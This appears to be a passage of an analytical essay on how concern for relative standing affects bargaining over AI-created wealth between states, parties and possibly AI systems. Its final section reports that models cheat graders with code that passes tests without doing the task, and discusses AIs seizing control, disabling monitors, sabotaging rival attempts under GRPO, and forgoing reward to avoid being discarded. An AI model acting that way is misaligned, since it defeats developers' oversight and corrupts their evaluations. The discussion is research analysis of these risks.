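A party can therefore care a good deal about comparisons and still accept a modest share, provided the total becomes large enough. With a weight of 0.5 on comparisons, a party will accept a millionth of a total of 10¹² units. At 0.9, the minimum share falls far more slowly as the total grows, halving with each roughly thousandfold increase, and at 1 it doesn't fall at all.

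With a total of 10¹², the 0.01% that Shulman and Bostrom imagine for humans is acceptable up to a weight of 0.67. An offer of 1% is acceptable up to 0.83, and 10% up to 0.92. Estimates from happiness data range from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so they don't show whether most people would accept these offers.

A party with a high weight, such as 0.9, would rather both sides stayed at 1 unit than accept 1% of 10¹² units, even though that share is ten billion times what it has. Few people would make that choice about their own income. A government might make it about military strength, because becoming ten billion times stronger would not protect it from a rival a hundred times stronger than itself.

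The reference group matters as much as the weight. If every citizen of a country receives the same dividend from AI wealth and compares himself only with fellow citizens, then g equals h. Any growth then satisfies everyone whose weight is below 1, however much the owners of the AI companies keep.

### When growth does not lower the minimum

Fehr and Schmidt's function, which counts gaps instead of ratios, gives a very different answer. Let the total be 1 and suppose that one side offers the other a share s. The side that receives the offer is behind by 1 − 2s, so accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s), where α is its dislike of being behind. If refusing leaves both sides with nothing, the smallest share it will accept is

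α/(1 + 2α).

The minimum share a party will accept is 25% when α is 0.5 and 44% when α is 4. Fehr and Schmidt think some people have an α as high as 4, which means they would give up a dollar to take $1.25 from somebody who is ahead of them. The minimum share stays below half however high α is, and it doesn't depend on the size of the total. If the total were 10¹² units, a party with an α of 0.5 would refuse 240 billion, while a party with a logarithmic utility function and a positional weight of 0.5 would accept a million.

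Two parties that both care about fairness, or both care about status, can therefore differ by a factor of 250,000 in what they demand, because one measures absolute gaps and the other measures ratios. In the ultimatum experiments, participants refused offers less often as the stakes rose. This is evidence that people don't give absolute gaps a fixed weight, at least when they are as poor as the participants were.

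Ratios aren't always safe for modest shares either. To explain the Easterlin paradox, Clark and colleagues use a second function, in which the absolute part is resource-satiable and only the ratio part is logarithmic. A general rise in income then adds less and less to utility, while an extra step up in status never loses its value, because other people's incomes rise too. A version for two parties that start with 1 unit each is

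U = x/(x + 1) + b·ln(x/y),

where b is the weight on the ratio. The first term starts at ½ and can never exceed 1. Growth can therefore compensate a party for falling behind by ½ at most, and the party refuses any division in which its ratio to the rival is below e^(−1/(2b)). If b is 1, it demands at least 38% of the total, however large the total becomes. If b is 0.1, it demands about 0.7%, which is modest but also cannot shrink any further.

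This complicates the case for modest shares, which is strongest when people's absolute wants are easy to satisfy. Such people have little left to gain from growth, so more of it soon can't compensate them for a lower position.

All these minimums assume that a party can block the agreement by refusing. Fehr and Schmidt also study a game in which one proposer offers a share to several responders and a random draw picks one of those who accept. Suppose each responder has an α of 0.5 and doesn't mind being ahead. The largest share they can hold out for is 25% when there is one responder, 4.5% when there are ten and 0.5% when there are a hundred. If even one responder doesn't mind being behind, that share drops to zero. Each responder knows that if somebody else accepts, he will be behind the proposer anyway, so he may as well try to get the money. In an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière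 that Fehr and Schmidt describe, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero by the fifth round.

An AI company that needs a licence from only one of a hundred countries could therefore get it cheaply, even if all hundred resented the terms. If it needed a licence from every country, the most positional one would set the price.

### When refusing means a race

In the examples so far, a party that refuses an agreement loses only the gains from it. Great powers competing over AI may end up worse off than that if they refuse. Suppose they are in Forethought's race for 10,000 units, which leaves the loser with 1, but one side now has an 80% chance of winning.

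With positional weight a, winning is worth ln 10,000 to either side, and losing is worth −a·ln 10,000 because the rival then has everything. The race is therefore worth (0.8 − 0.2a)·ln 10,000 to the favourite and (0.2 − 0.8a)·ln 10,000 to the underdog. Each side will accept a division that gives it at least as much utility as the race, and this determines the range of holdings for the favourite that both sides would accept. The last column shows the same range for either side when the odds are even.

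| Positional weight of both sides | Favourite's holdings, 80% chance | Either side's holdings, even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,585 to 9,994 | 100 to 9,900 |
| 0.25 | 7,245 to 9,990 | 314 to 9,686 |
| 0.5 | 9,761 to 9,984 | 951 to 9,049 |
| 0.75 | 9,927 to 9,975 | 2,539 to 7,461 |
| 0.9 | 9,951 to 9,967 | 3,990 to 6,010 |
| 1 | 9,960 only | 5,000 only |

When neither side cares about comparisons, the range of splits both will accept covers 84% of the total, even with a clear favourite. When comparisons have a weight of 0.5, that range shrinks to about 2%, and the underdog gets almost nothing anywhere in it. The favourite stops accepting an even split at a weight of only 0.17. With even odds, the range still covers 81% of the total at a weight of 0.5.

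To see why the favourite becomes so demanding, suppose an agreement would give it 9,000 units and the underdog 1,000. Winning the race instead would raise the favourite's holdings by 11% and cut its rival's by a factor of 1,000. A side that cares only about its own holdings would gain little from winning. But at a weight of 0.5, the rival's loss adds more than 30 times as much to the favourite's utility as the extra units do.

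This violates Fearon's assumption that neither side likes gambling. When the total is fixed, a party with the utility function above is risk-averse while the ratio of its holdings to its rival's is below 1/√a, and prefers gambles above that. At a weight of 0.5, it switches when it holds about 59% of the total. Fearon compares a leader who likes such gambles to a compulsive gambler, and doubts that there have been many, with Hitler as a possible exception. But a positional leader can prefer gambles without enjoying danger, because each further unit taken from its rival improves the ratio by more than the last one did. A leader who is already well ahead therefore has a reason to risk the lead for a chance to get everything.

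The underdog's preferences matter much less than the favourite's. If the underdog's positional weight rises from 0 to 1, the smallest amount it will accept rises from 6 units to 40. The same change in the favourite raises its minimum from 1,585 to 9,960. In the earlier case, where refusing left both sides as they were, a positional party could hold out for a large share even if it would end up the poorer one. The underdog can't do that here, because losing the race would leave it further behind than any agreement in the range would.

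Every row of the table includes the division in which the favourite gets 9,960 units and the underdog gets 40, or each gets 5,000 if the odds are even. Neither side would prefer the race to this division at any positional weight from 0 to 1, even if their weights differ, so neither would need to know how positional the other was. An underdog that received 0.4% of the total would be unlikely to consider this fair, but if it raced, it would have a four in five chance of being left with 1 unit.

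Overoptimism can also more easily eliminate a narrow range of acceptable agreements. Fearon points out that two optimistic sides may find no agreement they both prefer to fighting. In his $100 example, if each is sure of winning, each demands at least $80. Suppose the favourite in the race correctly believes it has an 80% chance of winning, while the underdog overestimates its own chance. If both have a positional weight of 0, some agreement is acceptable to both even if the underdog thinks it has a 98% chance. At a weight of 0.5, no agreement is acceptable to both once the underdog puts its chance above 40%. At 0.9, the limit is 22%, barely above the true 20%.

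Such disagreements are likely when victory depends on AI. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems with roughly human-level power. He argues that the two sides would often disagree about their chances of winning, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Even a good bargain may fail, he adds, if one side expects the other to become much stronger and demand new terms. Both problems can arise even if nobody cares about status, but they are more likely to prevent a deal when the bargaining range is narrow.

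### What a costly race changes

The race in the table destroys only the loser's last few units. Destruction usually widens the range of splits that both sides will accept. In Goldstein's version of the model, war destroys a fraction of the resources. If the odds are even and war destroys 20%, fighting is worth 40% of the total to each side, so they can agree on any split that gives each side between 40% and 60%.

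Each side will accept less if a race would be destructive, but positional preferences weaken this effect, because a side suffers less from its own losses if its rival loses too. If a race leaves each side with a fraction k of what it would otherwise end up with, the value of racing falls by (1 − a)·ln(1/k), where a is the weight on relative position. At a weight of 0.5, destroying half of everything would lower the favourite's minimum from 9,761 units to 9,543, and destroying nine tenths would lower it to about 8,280. At a weight of 1, the destruction would not change the minimum.

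In the case of 1, the two utilities are ln(x/y) and ln(y/x), which add up to zero. Whatever makes one side better off makes the other worse off by the same amount, and destroying resources can't change that. Only a cost that matters to both sides apart from their holdings can restore a range of divisions that both would accept. Fearon measures costs in utility, so his model can include soldiers' deaths, or the fear that both sides will lose control of the AI they are racing to build. If such a cost were as bad for each side as having its ratio to the other halved, then at even odds both would accept any division that gave each at least a third. With an 80% favourite, the range would run from 9,921 to 9,980.

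Deaths and shared dangers can motivate purely positional rivals to reach an agreement, but money can't. A negotiator facing such rivals would do better to talk about the risk of catastrophe than about lost growth.

A party may also care only about who comes first, whatever the margin. First place is indivisible, and Fearon accepts that a dispute over something indivisible could in principle lead rational states to war, but he doesn't think this happens often, because states can add payments, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But nobody suggested alternating reigns for the two princes whose rival claims to the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War, and Fearon thinks convention would have made such a plan unworkable at home. Powell (2006) denies that indivisible stakes remove the bargaining range, and puts more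 weight on large, rapid shifts in power. For positional parties, drawing lots is more promising than payments. A payment large enough to matter to the loser also changes who is richer, whereas a lottery with the same odds as the race gives each side the same chance of coming first, and neither has to race.

### Whether abundance softens the conflict

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argues that abundance can soften positional conflict "to some degree", since everyone could live well despite large gaps in wealth. But a person who lives well may still want to overtake a rival. Drexler's test, the temptation to seize 90% of the total instead of a fair half, can show whether growth makes trying to seize the larger share less attractive. Suppose again that two actors start with equal holdings and that a failed attempt leaves both where they started. The table gives the highest chance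 of failure an actor would accept.

| Positional weight | After growth of 50% | After thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 75% |
| 1 | any below 100% | any below 100% |

Growth reduces the temptation at every weight below 1, so Drexler's hedged claim still holds, but the effect is much smaller than in his own calculation. Seizing 90% now brings a second benefit, because the rival's holdings fall to a fifth of what they would have been, and growth doesn't reduce this benefit. Growth also adds only (1 − a) times as much to the value of the fair half as it would for an actor who ignores the rival. To bring the tolerable risk down to 8%, the economy would have to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁴ at a weight of 0.5 and about 10¹⁰⁴ at a weight of 0.9.

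The result is better for Drexler if an actor who tries and fails keeps only its starting unit while the rival takes all the rest. Even a purely positional actor would then tolerate a 76% chance of failure after growth of 50%, but only 22% after thousandfold growth, because the more the economy grows, the further behind a failed attempt would leave the actor. Abundance can therefore deter positional parties as well, provided that only those who keep an agreement share in the growth.

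### Spending the new wealth on rank

Rivals who reach an agreement may go on competing with what it gives them. A simple contest model shows how much of their wealth this could use up. Two rivals each have wealth w. Each spends part of it on whatever confers rank and consumes the rest. A rival that spends s while the other spends t gets a fraction s/(s + t) of the available status, and its utility is

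ln(w − s) + v·s/(s + t),

where v is the value of having all the status. Each rival spends more until the last unit would be worth as much as consumption. Spending one more unit costs 1/(w − s) in consumption and brings v·t/(s + t)² in status. The rivals are alike, so they spend the same amount, and the gain becomes v/(4s). Setting this equal to the cost gives

s/w = v/(4 + v).

If v is 1, each spends a fifth of its wealth, whether that is 20 units out of 100 or 200,000 out of a million. Each ends up with half of the status, as it would have if both had spent almost nothing. Growth still makes them better off, because each consumes the remaining four fifths of a larger fortune, but it doesn't reduce the fraction they spend on the contest.

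The answer depends on how quickly the returns to consumption diminish. In the next table, the value of consumption is w − s for linear rivals and 1 − 1/(w − s) for satiable ones, instead of ln(w − s). The value of status is set in each case so that rivals with 100 units each spend 20% on status.

| Wealth of each rival | Linear | Logarithmic | Satiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
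| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20% | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 20% | 98% |

Linear rivals spend only 20 units on rank because they always have a better use for another unit. Satiable rivals spend most of a large fortune on rank, like the parents who save for their sons' marriages. They may accept small shares that are enough for their comfort, but they would then have a strong reason to seek more so they could compete for rank.

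The harm this does depends on what the rivals buy. If they bid for an old painting, the money goes to the seller and society loses nothing. Building palaces uses up labour and materials, and building weapons may also endanger other people. The model also assumes that rivals can always buy rank with money and that rank stays equally valuable to them as they grow richer. Either assumption could be false.

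Positional rivals can still both gain by agreeing to cut their spending on the contest by the same proportion, which leaves their relative position unchanged and gives each more to consume. Two logarithmic rivals who each spend a fifth of their wealth on the contest could raise their consumption by up to a quarter this way, and two satiable rivals with a million units each could raise theirs more than fiftyfold. But each would be tempted to spend a little more than the other, so the agreement would hold only if each could see what the other was spending.

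## Relative gains between states

Rivals who compete for status can save money by agreeing to spend less on the contest. States that compete in arms could do the same, but a state that disarms while its rival cheats may lose a war. Its leaders have a reason to watch the rival's wealth closely even if they don't care about rank, because the rival can turn wealth into weapons.

Much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that without a world government, even states that are satisfied with what they have find it hard to reach goals they share. If two such states don't trust each other, each may want to be stronger than the other as a precaution, but only one can be.

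### The realist objection

Realists see international politics mainly as a competition for power and security. One of them, Kenneth Waltz, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that insecure states ask who will gain more from a deal, because the state that gains more may use its advantage to harm the other. He added that even very large gains for both would not persuade them to cooperate while each feared what the other would do with its new strength. This challenges the argument for modest shares, because if AI made both sides a thousand times richer, it would also give each a thousand times as much to spend on military force.

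Joseph Grieco developed the objection in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). His opponents, the liberal institutionalists, accepted that the lack of a world government makes cooperation harder but thought that international institutions could help, partly by exposing cheats. Grieco replied that a state may refuse even an agreement that nobody would break, if its partner would gain more. He wrote the state's utility as

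U = V − k(W − V),

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's larger gain and k is its sensitivity to the gap. A deal that brings the state 3 units and its partner 5 is worth 3 − 2k, so the state refuses if k is above 1.5. Grieco expected k to be higher between enemies than between allies. He called such states defensive positionalists, meaning that they mainly want to avoid falling behind. Like Fehr and Schmidt's function, the formula counts gaps, so a state offered 1% of the gains accepts only if k is below about 0.01, however large the gains are.

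The institutionalists often relied on a game called the prisoner's dilemma. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, gives a version in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses 10. Defecting is the better choice in a single round. But over three rounds, each player loses 3 if both always cooperate and 15 if both always defect, so players who expect to keep meeting can gain by cooperating. A state that cares only about how its losses compare with the other player's has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, because the gap is zero in both cases, and defecting against a cooperator would put it 10 ahead.

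The same post points out that the repeated game assumes both players survive to the next round. It also distinguishes the division of a disputed thing, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, from the benefits that follow once the dispute is settled. When China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their border in 1993, India got less than it wanted, even if goodwill followed. Growth from AI would be one of these later benefits, and it can make an unequal division easier to accept only if the side that gets more doesn't turn the extra wealth into force.

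### When force is cheap

Both camps explained states' behaviour by their preferences. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, instead linked their concern for relative gains to the constraints they face. The states in his model want only absolute gains, but a state that falls behind now may be attacked later. They therefore reject agreements that favour a rival when the losses from fighting would be low enough to make war a real option, but accept them when the losses would be too high.

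A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. States A and B start with 10 units each, and a technology agreement would leave A with 40 and B with 15. Either state can then attack, and the winner takes whatever the war doesn't destroy. Suppose a state's odds of winning are the square of the ratio of its resources to its rival's, so that a state with twice as much has odds of four to one. A would then have an 88% chance of winning.

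If war destroys 10% of the total, attacking is worth 43.4 units to A, more than the 40 it has, and B can expect only 6.1. A might not need to fight, since B would give up a lot to avoid such a war. B therefore refuses the agreement and stays at 10, although it would have gained 50% if A had left it alone. If war destroys 20%, attacking is worth only 38.6 to A, so A keeps the peace and B can safely accept. A stops gaining from an attack when war destroys about 17% of the total.

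An observer who applied the formula from the bargaining examples to B's refusal would conclude that B had a positional weight of at least 0.29. B's true weight is zero, and the apparent weight would disappear if the cost of war rose modestly. A negotiator who misread B's motive might offer it a larger share when it would have accepted 15 units and better protection.

Whether A gains by attacking depends as much on military technology as on the damage from war. If A's chance of winning equaled its share of the resources, 40 out of 55, A would never gain by attacking, because it would expect to end up with what it already had, minus the damage.

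Arms can also make peace less attractive to the states that pay for them. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, showed that this can happen even without uncertainty about the other side's territorial aims. Suppose two equal states each have 100 units a year. War would give each an even chance of taking everything, destroy 20% of it, and leave the winner with no need for an army. War is then worth 80 units a year to each side, while peace is worth 100 minus the arms budget. Once each spends more than 20 on arms, both would rather fight. So a state that arms to deter its rival also becomes less content with peace, and the rival has to arm more in response. If both sides spend a fixed percentage of their income on arms, growth doesn't change whether they prefer war to peace.

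### Two powers and many

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that the realist objection is strongest when there are only two states. Suppose a deal would bring state A 20 units and state B 10, and B cares only about its own gain minus the average gain of all other states. The table shows what the deal is worth to B, and how B fares if it refuses and A makes the same deal with a third state, C.

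| Number of states | B signs | A signs with C instead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −10 | no third state |
| 3 | 0 | −15 |
| 5 | 5 | −7.5 |
| 11 | 8 | −3 |

B refuses the deal when there are only two states but accepts it when there are five, even though its partner gains twice as much, because the deal puts B ahead of the other three. B also has reason to join because it does badly if it stays out while others sign. Snidal adds that even between two states, a concern for relative gains matters much less if the situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma. Grieco disputed the assumptions behind the result about the number of states, and Snidal answered in 1993 with a further proof that the result didn't depend on them.

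The example depends on whom B compares itself with. If A is the only state that could threaten B, other countries' gains don't matter to B, and the first row applies again. The United States and China are close to that position in AI. Snidal acknowledged that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states matter most. His argument is more encouraging for a middle-sized country deciding whether to accept a deal from an AI power. The country may lose ground to that power by accepting, but it would lose more ground to its neighbours by refusing.

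### What safety would not satisfy

Governments also want prestige, which protection does not provide. In 1962 President Kennedy told the head of NASA that he was not that interested in space and that the point of going to the Moon was to beat the Soviet Union. Safety was part of the motive for the space race as a whole, because rockets had military uses, but landing on the Moon first made Americans no safer than landing second would have.

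The two motives respond differently to the same events.

| Change | State that wants safety | State that wants prestige |
|---|---|---|
| The rival grows much richer, but neither can attack the other | no complaint | worse off |
| Attack becomes easier, with wealth unchanged | worse off | no complaint |
| The rival publicly achieves a famous first | no complaint, unless it has military uses | worse off |
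| The rival gains a secret military lead | worse off | no complaint until people find out |

In AI, the desire for safety and the desire for prestige are hard to separate, because the same system may win a mathematics prize and find weaknesses in a rival's computer networks. A government that says it must build superintelligence first for its own protection may believe it, or may mostly want the prestige. One way to find out is to offer it safety without the lead, for instance through a treaty that both sides could verify and that kept them from using AI to attack each other. A government that only wanted safety would be interested, but the treaty wouldn't satisfy one that wanted the prestige of being first. If the rival has no plans to attack, it gives up little by offering this protection.

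### Whether defence can hold between unequal powers

Drexler claims in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that states can be secure even if they hold very unequal resources. He writes that in economically and technologically possible situations, what one actor holds need not threaten another. If he is right, a state that wants only safety could accept a modest share. He calls this question central to his proposal, but he doesn't argue for his answer there.

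The claim is demanding. A state with 1% of the total faces a rival with 99 times its resources. According to an old military rule of thumb, an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength to win. By that rule, a state with a quarter of the total could defend itself, but one with 1% could not.

Nuclear weapons offer better support for Drexler, because a state needs only enough of them that some would survive an attack and do terrible damage in return. Once it has that many, its rival's wealth matters much less, and security behaves like a resource-satiable want. In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, will not change this, because even a state with an enormous economic and conventional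 military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

Some arithmetic makes his view plausible. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads, and AI gives its rival a 99% chance of destroying or intercepting each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one warhead gets through is above 99.99%. Even if the rival has a 99.9% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through is still 63%.

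The outcomes might not be independent, though, because an attacker that broke into the command system might disable every warhead at once. Fearon replies that defenders can use decoys, unpredictable movements, computers with no outside connection and alternative ways of delivering the weapons, and that the attacker could never test such a complex operation in real conditions. This seems right for large, well-maintained arsenals. The argument doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons unless an ally's arsenal protects them. It also doesn't cover everything AI might do to a poorer state. Fearon himself worries that AGI could help people subvert whole societies and put weapons of mass destruction within reach of individuals. A government would struggle to make a credible threat of nuclear war over a propaganda campaign whose source it can't prove.

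### Fear of falling behind

Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that even an unworkable first strike may cause a war if leaders believe it would work. Miles Brundage warns there that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent.

Suppose state B would have a 30% chance of winning a war against state A today but expects only a 5% chance once A's new AI system is ready. Even if war would destroy half of everything, fighting now gives B an expected 15% of today's total, compared with less than 5% if it fights later. A could promise B a 20% share to keep the peace, but A will have little reason to keep that promise once the system works, and B knows this. Scholars often use this commitment problem to explain the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake an established one. B would make the same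 calculation if it had overestimated A's system.

If B can't catch up in AI, it may instead build weapons that could destroy A's data centres, which would give A a reason to hide its progress. Secrecy makes B even less sure how much time it has. Conventional arms may not help B much if A's automated factories can outproduce B many times over, which gives B another reason to act early.

Contributors to the collection disagree about whether a faster race would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in the long period when nobody knows who has what, so quick and open progress could steady expectations. Brundage thinks speed leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, and a state that fears an attack on its data centres will be reluctant to be open about them.

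### Four ways to hold a bargain together

Forethought discusses several mechanisms that might keep two great powers to an agreement to share future resources. If one works, a state may stop caring how wealthy its rival is, because that wealth no longer threatens it. Or it may still care, and keep to the agreement only because it fears punishment.

Under balanced growth, both powers expand in proportion and answer small violations with small retaliation. This works only if each can see what the other has, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. Forethought compares this with the American and Soviet treaties on nuclear arms, which relied on satellites and inspections. One treaty limited defences against missiles, so both sides stayed vulnerable and had less to gain from attacking. Similarly, two AI powers might each keep a way to disable the other's systems.

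Patience discourages only small violations. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 unit a year, and a small violation brings 1 extra unit this year but halves the value of every later year. A state will cooperate if it values next year at least two thirds as much as this one. But if a violation would give the state control of nearly everything, it has no retaliation to fear, and patience makes the violation more tempting because a patient state cares more about the years of control ahead.

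Balanced growth is even harder to maintain when economies grow quickly. Suppose one side secretly grows at twice the agreed rate, and the other takes six months to notice. If the agreed rate doubles resources every year, the cheating side will be 41% ahead. If it doubles them every month, the cheating side will have 64 times the other's resources. Forethought worries that a state could build the key technologies in secret. Balanced growth therefore restrains the security motive but doesn't remove it, because peace depends on each side continuing to measure the other's resources.

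Staged renegotiation would limit the first deal to resources likely to matter within, say, 20 years. Forethought points to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. But whoever is stronger at the review will get better terms, so both sides may race to be ahead by then.

Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* models two states that repeatedly divide territory, where the territory each holds now determines its odds of winning a war in the next period. The states avoid war as long as these odds change continuously with territory, so that a small transfer makes only a small difference. A state can then give up a little and still defend most of the rest. But if losing one more province would make its rival unbeatable, the state may fight to keep it. A decisive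 strategic advantage in AI could create a similar jump in power. Even without such a jump, many small concessions can leave a state with very little.

The same difficulty affects payments between the parties. Forethought argues that the trailing side usually gains most from an early deal, and can offer the leader a larger share to persuade it not to wait. That makes sense if both sides care only about their own holdings. If they also fear each other, every extra unit the weaker side pays makes the leader more dangerous. The weaker side would be safer paying in something the leader can't use as a weapon.

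With self-commitment devices, each power would hand some decisions to AI systems that carry out the agreement even when that power's government wants to break it. Such a system might retaliate in proportion to a violation. Forethought mentions a cruder precedent, the Soviet "Dead Hand", which was designed to order a nuclear strike if an attack had killed the leadership. A system might instead damage its own country if that country broke the agreement, which would make breaking it unprofitable.

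A threat of retaliation doesn't remove the security motive. The second kind of device could come closer to doing so, since a rival that can't use its wealth to gain an advantage in war is much less threatening. But the other side has to be sure that the device works and that nobody can switch it off. Forethought acknowledges that checking this could be as hard as checking for hidden weapons. Leaders would also have to install a machine that can harm their own country by mistake.

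The fourth device is a jointly built enforcer, an impartial force controlled by AI systems that both powers designed. It would resemble a police force within a country, where people who trust the police don't arm themselves when a neighbour gets richer. In the past, anyone who captured a world police force would have ruled the world, so nobody could safely build one. Forethought hopes that AI systems could be easy to inspect and impossible to tamper with. The two powers could also make themselves depend on each other by merging some functions, as European states did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency.

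The main reason to think AI might end the Thucydides trap is that a rising power, which can't bind its future leaders, might be able to give its weapons to an AI enforcer that will follow fixed rules indefinitely. If the enforcer obeyed its rules and remained stronger than either side, neither power would need to fear the other's wealth, and the security motive for seeking relative gains would largely disappear. But the enforcer would have to grow stronger as the economy grew, or a rich enough power could overwhelm it. The rules would probably reflect who was strong when the powers wrote them, and could lock other countries into that order. A government that cared about prestige might also refuse to build something stronger than its own forces.

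Forethought is unsure whether these devices could support so large an agreement, but is more hopeful than not and suggests using several together. It also warns that leaders may find the most promising ones too strange or untested to trust. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND and Perry World House collection that monitoring faces a further obstacle, because civilian and military AI are so similar that inspectors would have to look into a state's most sensitive commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies first agree on ways to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, such as separate hardware or watermarks that others can verify.

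### Where talks between the United States and China stand

The two governments have agreed on much less than this. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*).

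An incident channel could make a preventive attack less likely, because a government that can ask its rival about a suspicious event is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. But neither the channel nor the dialogue divides any wealth or power from AI. Neither government would learn from the channel how far ahead the other was, which both would need to know before they could agree to grow at the same pace.

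## Whether AI systems could want relative standing

Some proposals would make AI systems parties to an agreement by offering them a small share of resources in return for cooperation. Whether they would accept depends on what they want. Here, an AI "wants" something if it reliably acts to bring it about, whether or not it feels anything.

### Wants that cost little to satisfy

Developers train AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The system may then come to want the score itself. Current models sometimes cheat for high scores, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without doing the task.

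*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in 2026 by Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, argues that developers should consider granting such wants. They would do so as long as they didn't catch the AI behaving dangerously and granting them didn't make it much less useful or more ambitious. It compares these wants to hunger, which can lead a person to steal but is compatible with being a good person and takes little to satisfy.

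The argument covers an AI that wants a high score from a grader, since the grader can just award one. It also covers an AI that wants training to reinforce its behaviour, if it doesn't mind that the developers never use the retrained copy. It excludes wants that are harmful in themselves, such as a wish to disable the systems that monitor the AI. It also excludes a wish to influence the versions that do a company's most important work, and a wish for reward as a means to lasting power.

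Developers would set the payment at something the AI values as much as a 99% chance of getting the cheap thing it wants most. If all its unintended wants are cheap to satisfy, the AI should try to seize control only if its chance of success is above 99% times its confidence that the developers will keep paying. If it is only 80% confident, the threshold falls to about 79%, so even a generous payment does little to deter an AI that doesn't trust the developers.

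This is a small-scale version of the argument for modest shares, and it has a similar weakness. Redwood Research warns that if 90% of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is ambitious, satisfying the 90% leaves the ambitious part to largely determine what the AI does. A small positional preference could come to determine the AI's behavior in the same way.

It is also hard to find out what an AI wants. Redwood Research offered Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 charity donation, with $5 more for good work, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one conversation the model reluctantly chose the donation, and in another it declined both. It generally denied having preferences of this kind, but those denials may be true or may be what training taught it to write.

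### When training rewards beating others

Training often compares an AI's attempts with each other. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation, the AI makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt is scored. The method subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. It then strengthens the behaviour behind the attempts that scored above average.

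Suppose four attempts score 8, 6, 6 and 4. The average is 6, and the adjusted scores are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Doubling all four scores would leave the adjusted scores unchanged, so the training signal passes the scaling test for a purely positional preference.

Training that rewards an attempt for beating other attempts doesn't necessarily make the AI want relative standing. Attempts normally can't affect each other, so one can beat the others only by scoring higher. An AI that wants a high score therefore behaves exactly like one that wants a higher score than the others, and training doesn't favour either preference.

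The two behave differently once attempts can interfere with each other. Suppose one of the attempts that scored 6 cuts the best attempt's score from 8 to 0. The average falls to 4, and the saboteur's adjusted score rises from 0 to 0.82, although its own work is no better. Training would therefore strengthen the sabotage. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, briefly lists AIs with this motive as a possibility, calling them "zero-sum reward" seekers, but gives no example of an existing model that has the motive.

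Developers could give every attempt the top score, which would satisfy AIs that only want a high score, but they can't place every attempt above all the others. They might instead compare each attempt with deliberately poor ones. That would satisfy an AI that wants any favourable comparison, but not one that wants to beat its real rivals. Such rivalry could make people safer in one respect, because AIs that want to outdo each other may be less likely to conspire.

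Selection also happens between versions of a model, since a company has to decide which one to release. Redwood Research describes how this could produce an AI that wants influence:

- Developers give an AI control of its own reward in a sealed environment and tell it honestly that they have done so.
- An AI that wants only reward sets its reward to the maximum, which reveals the motive.
- The developers train that behaviour away or discard the version.
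- An AI that gives up reward now in order to stay in use passes the test and survives.

Whether an AI system has a positional preference depends on what it wants. Ten versions of a system can all stay in use if the company keeps running them. A version that is content to check code alongside other AIs might accept a deal. But if each version wants a larger share of the work than any other, at most one can succeed, however much work there is.

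Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) predicts that many AIs with motives shaped in this way would be easy to satisfy. An AI that wants to do the most crucial work would be relatively hard to satisfy, it argues, because the developers would have to trust it with that work. Such an AI could want the work without caring about rank, in the same way that an art lover can want a particular painting.

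A deal that works at first may also stop working. Redwood Research suggests that once an AI has all the influence it can get in the near term, a slight interest in long-term influence may begin to guide its decisions.

### Whether competition erodes other values

If many AI systems compete for resources, those best at spreading will eventually outnumber the rest, whatever values their developers gave them. The writer Scott Alexander has warned that such competition could eliminate every value that doesn't help its holder compete. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge doubts that this outcome is inevitable.

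One of his examples is plankton, which compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean yet remain diverse. When one species becomes very common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses, and its advantage shrinks. He argues that human kindness and loyalty also evolved under competition, because groups that cooperate defeat individuals who don't. He expects similar values to emerge among AIs if they have roughly equal power, deal with each other repeatedly, remember who cheated and can gain from trade.

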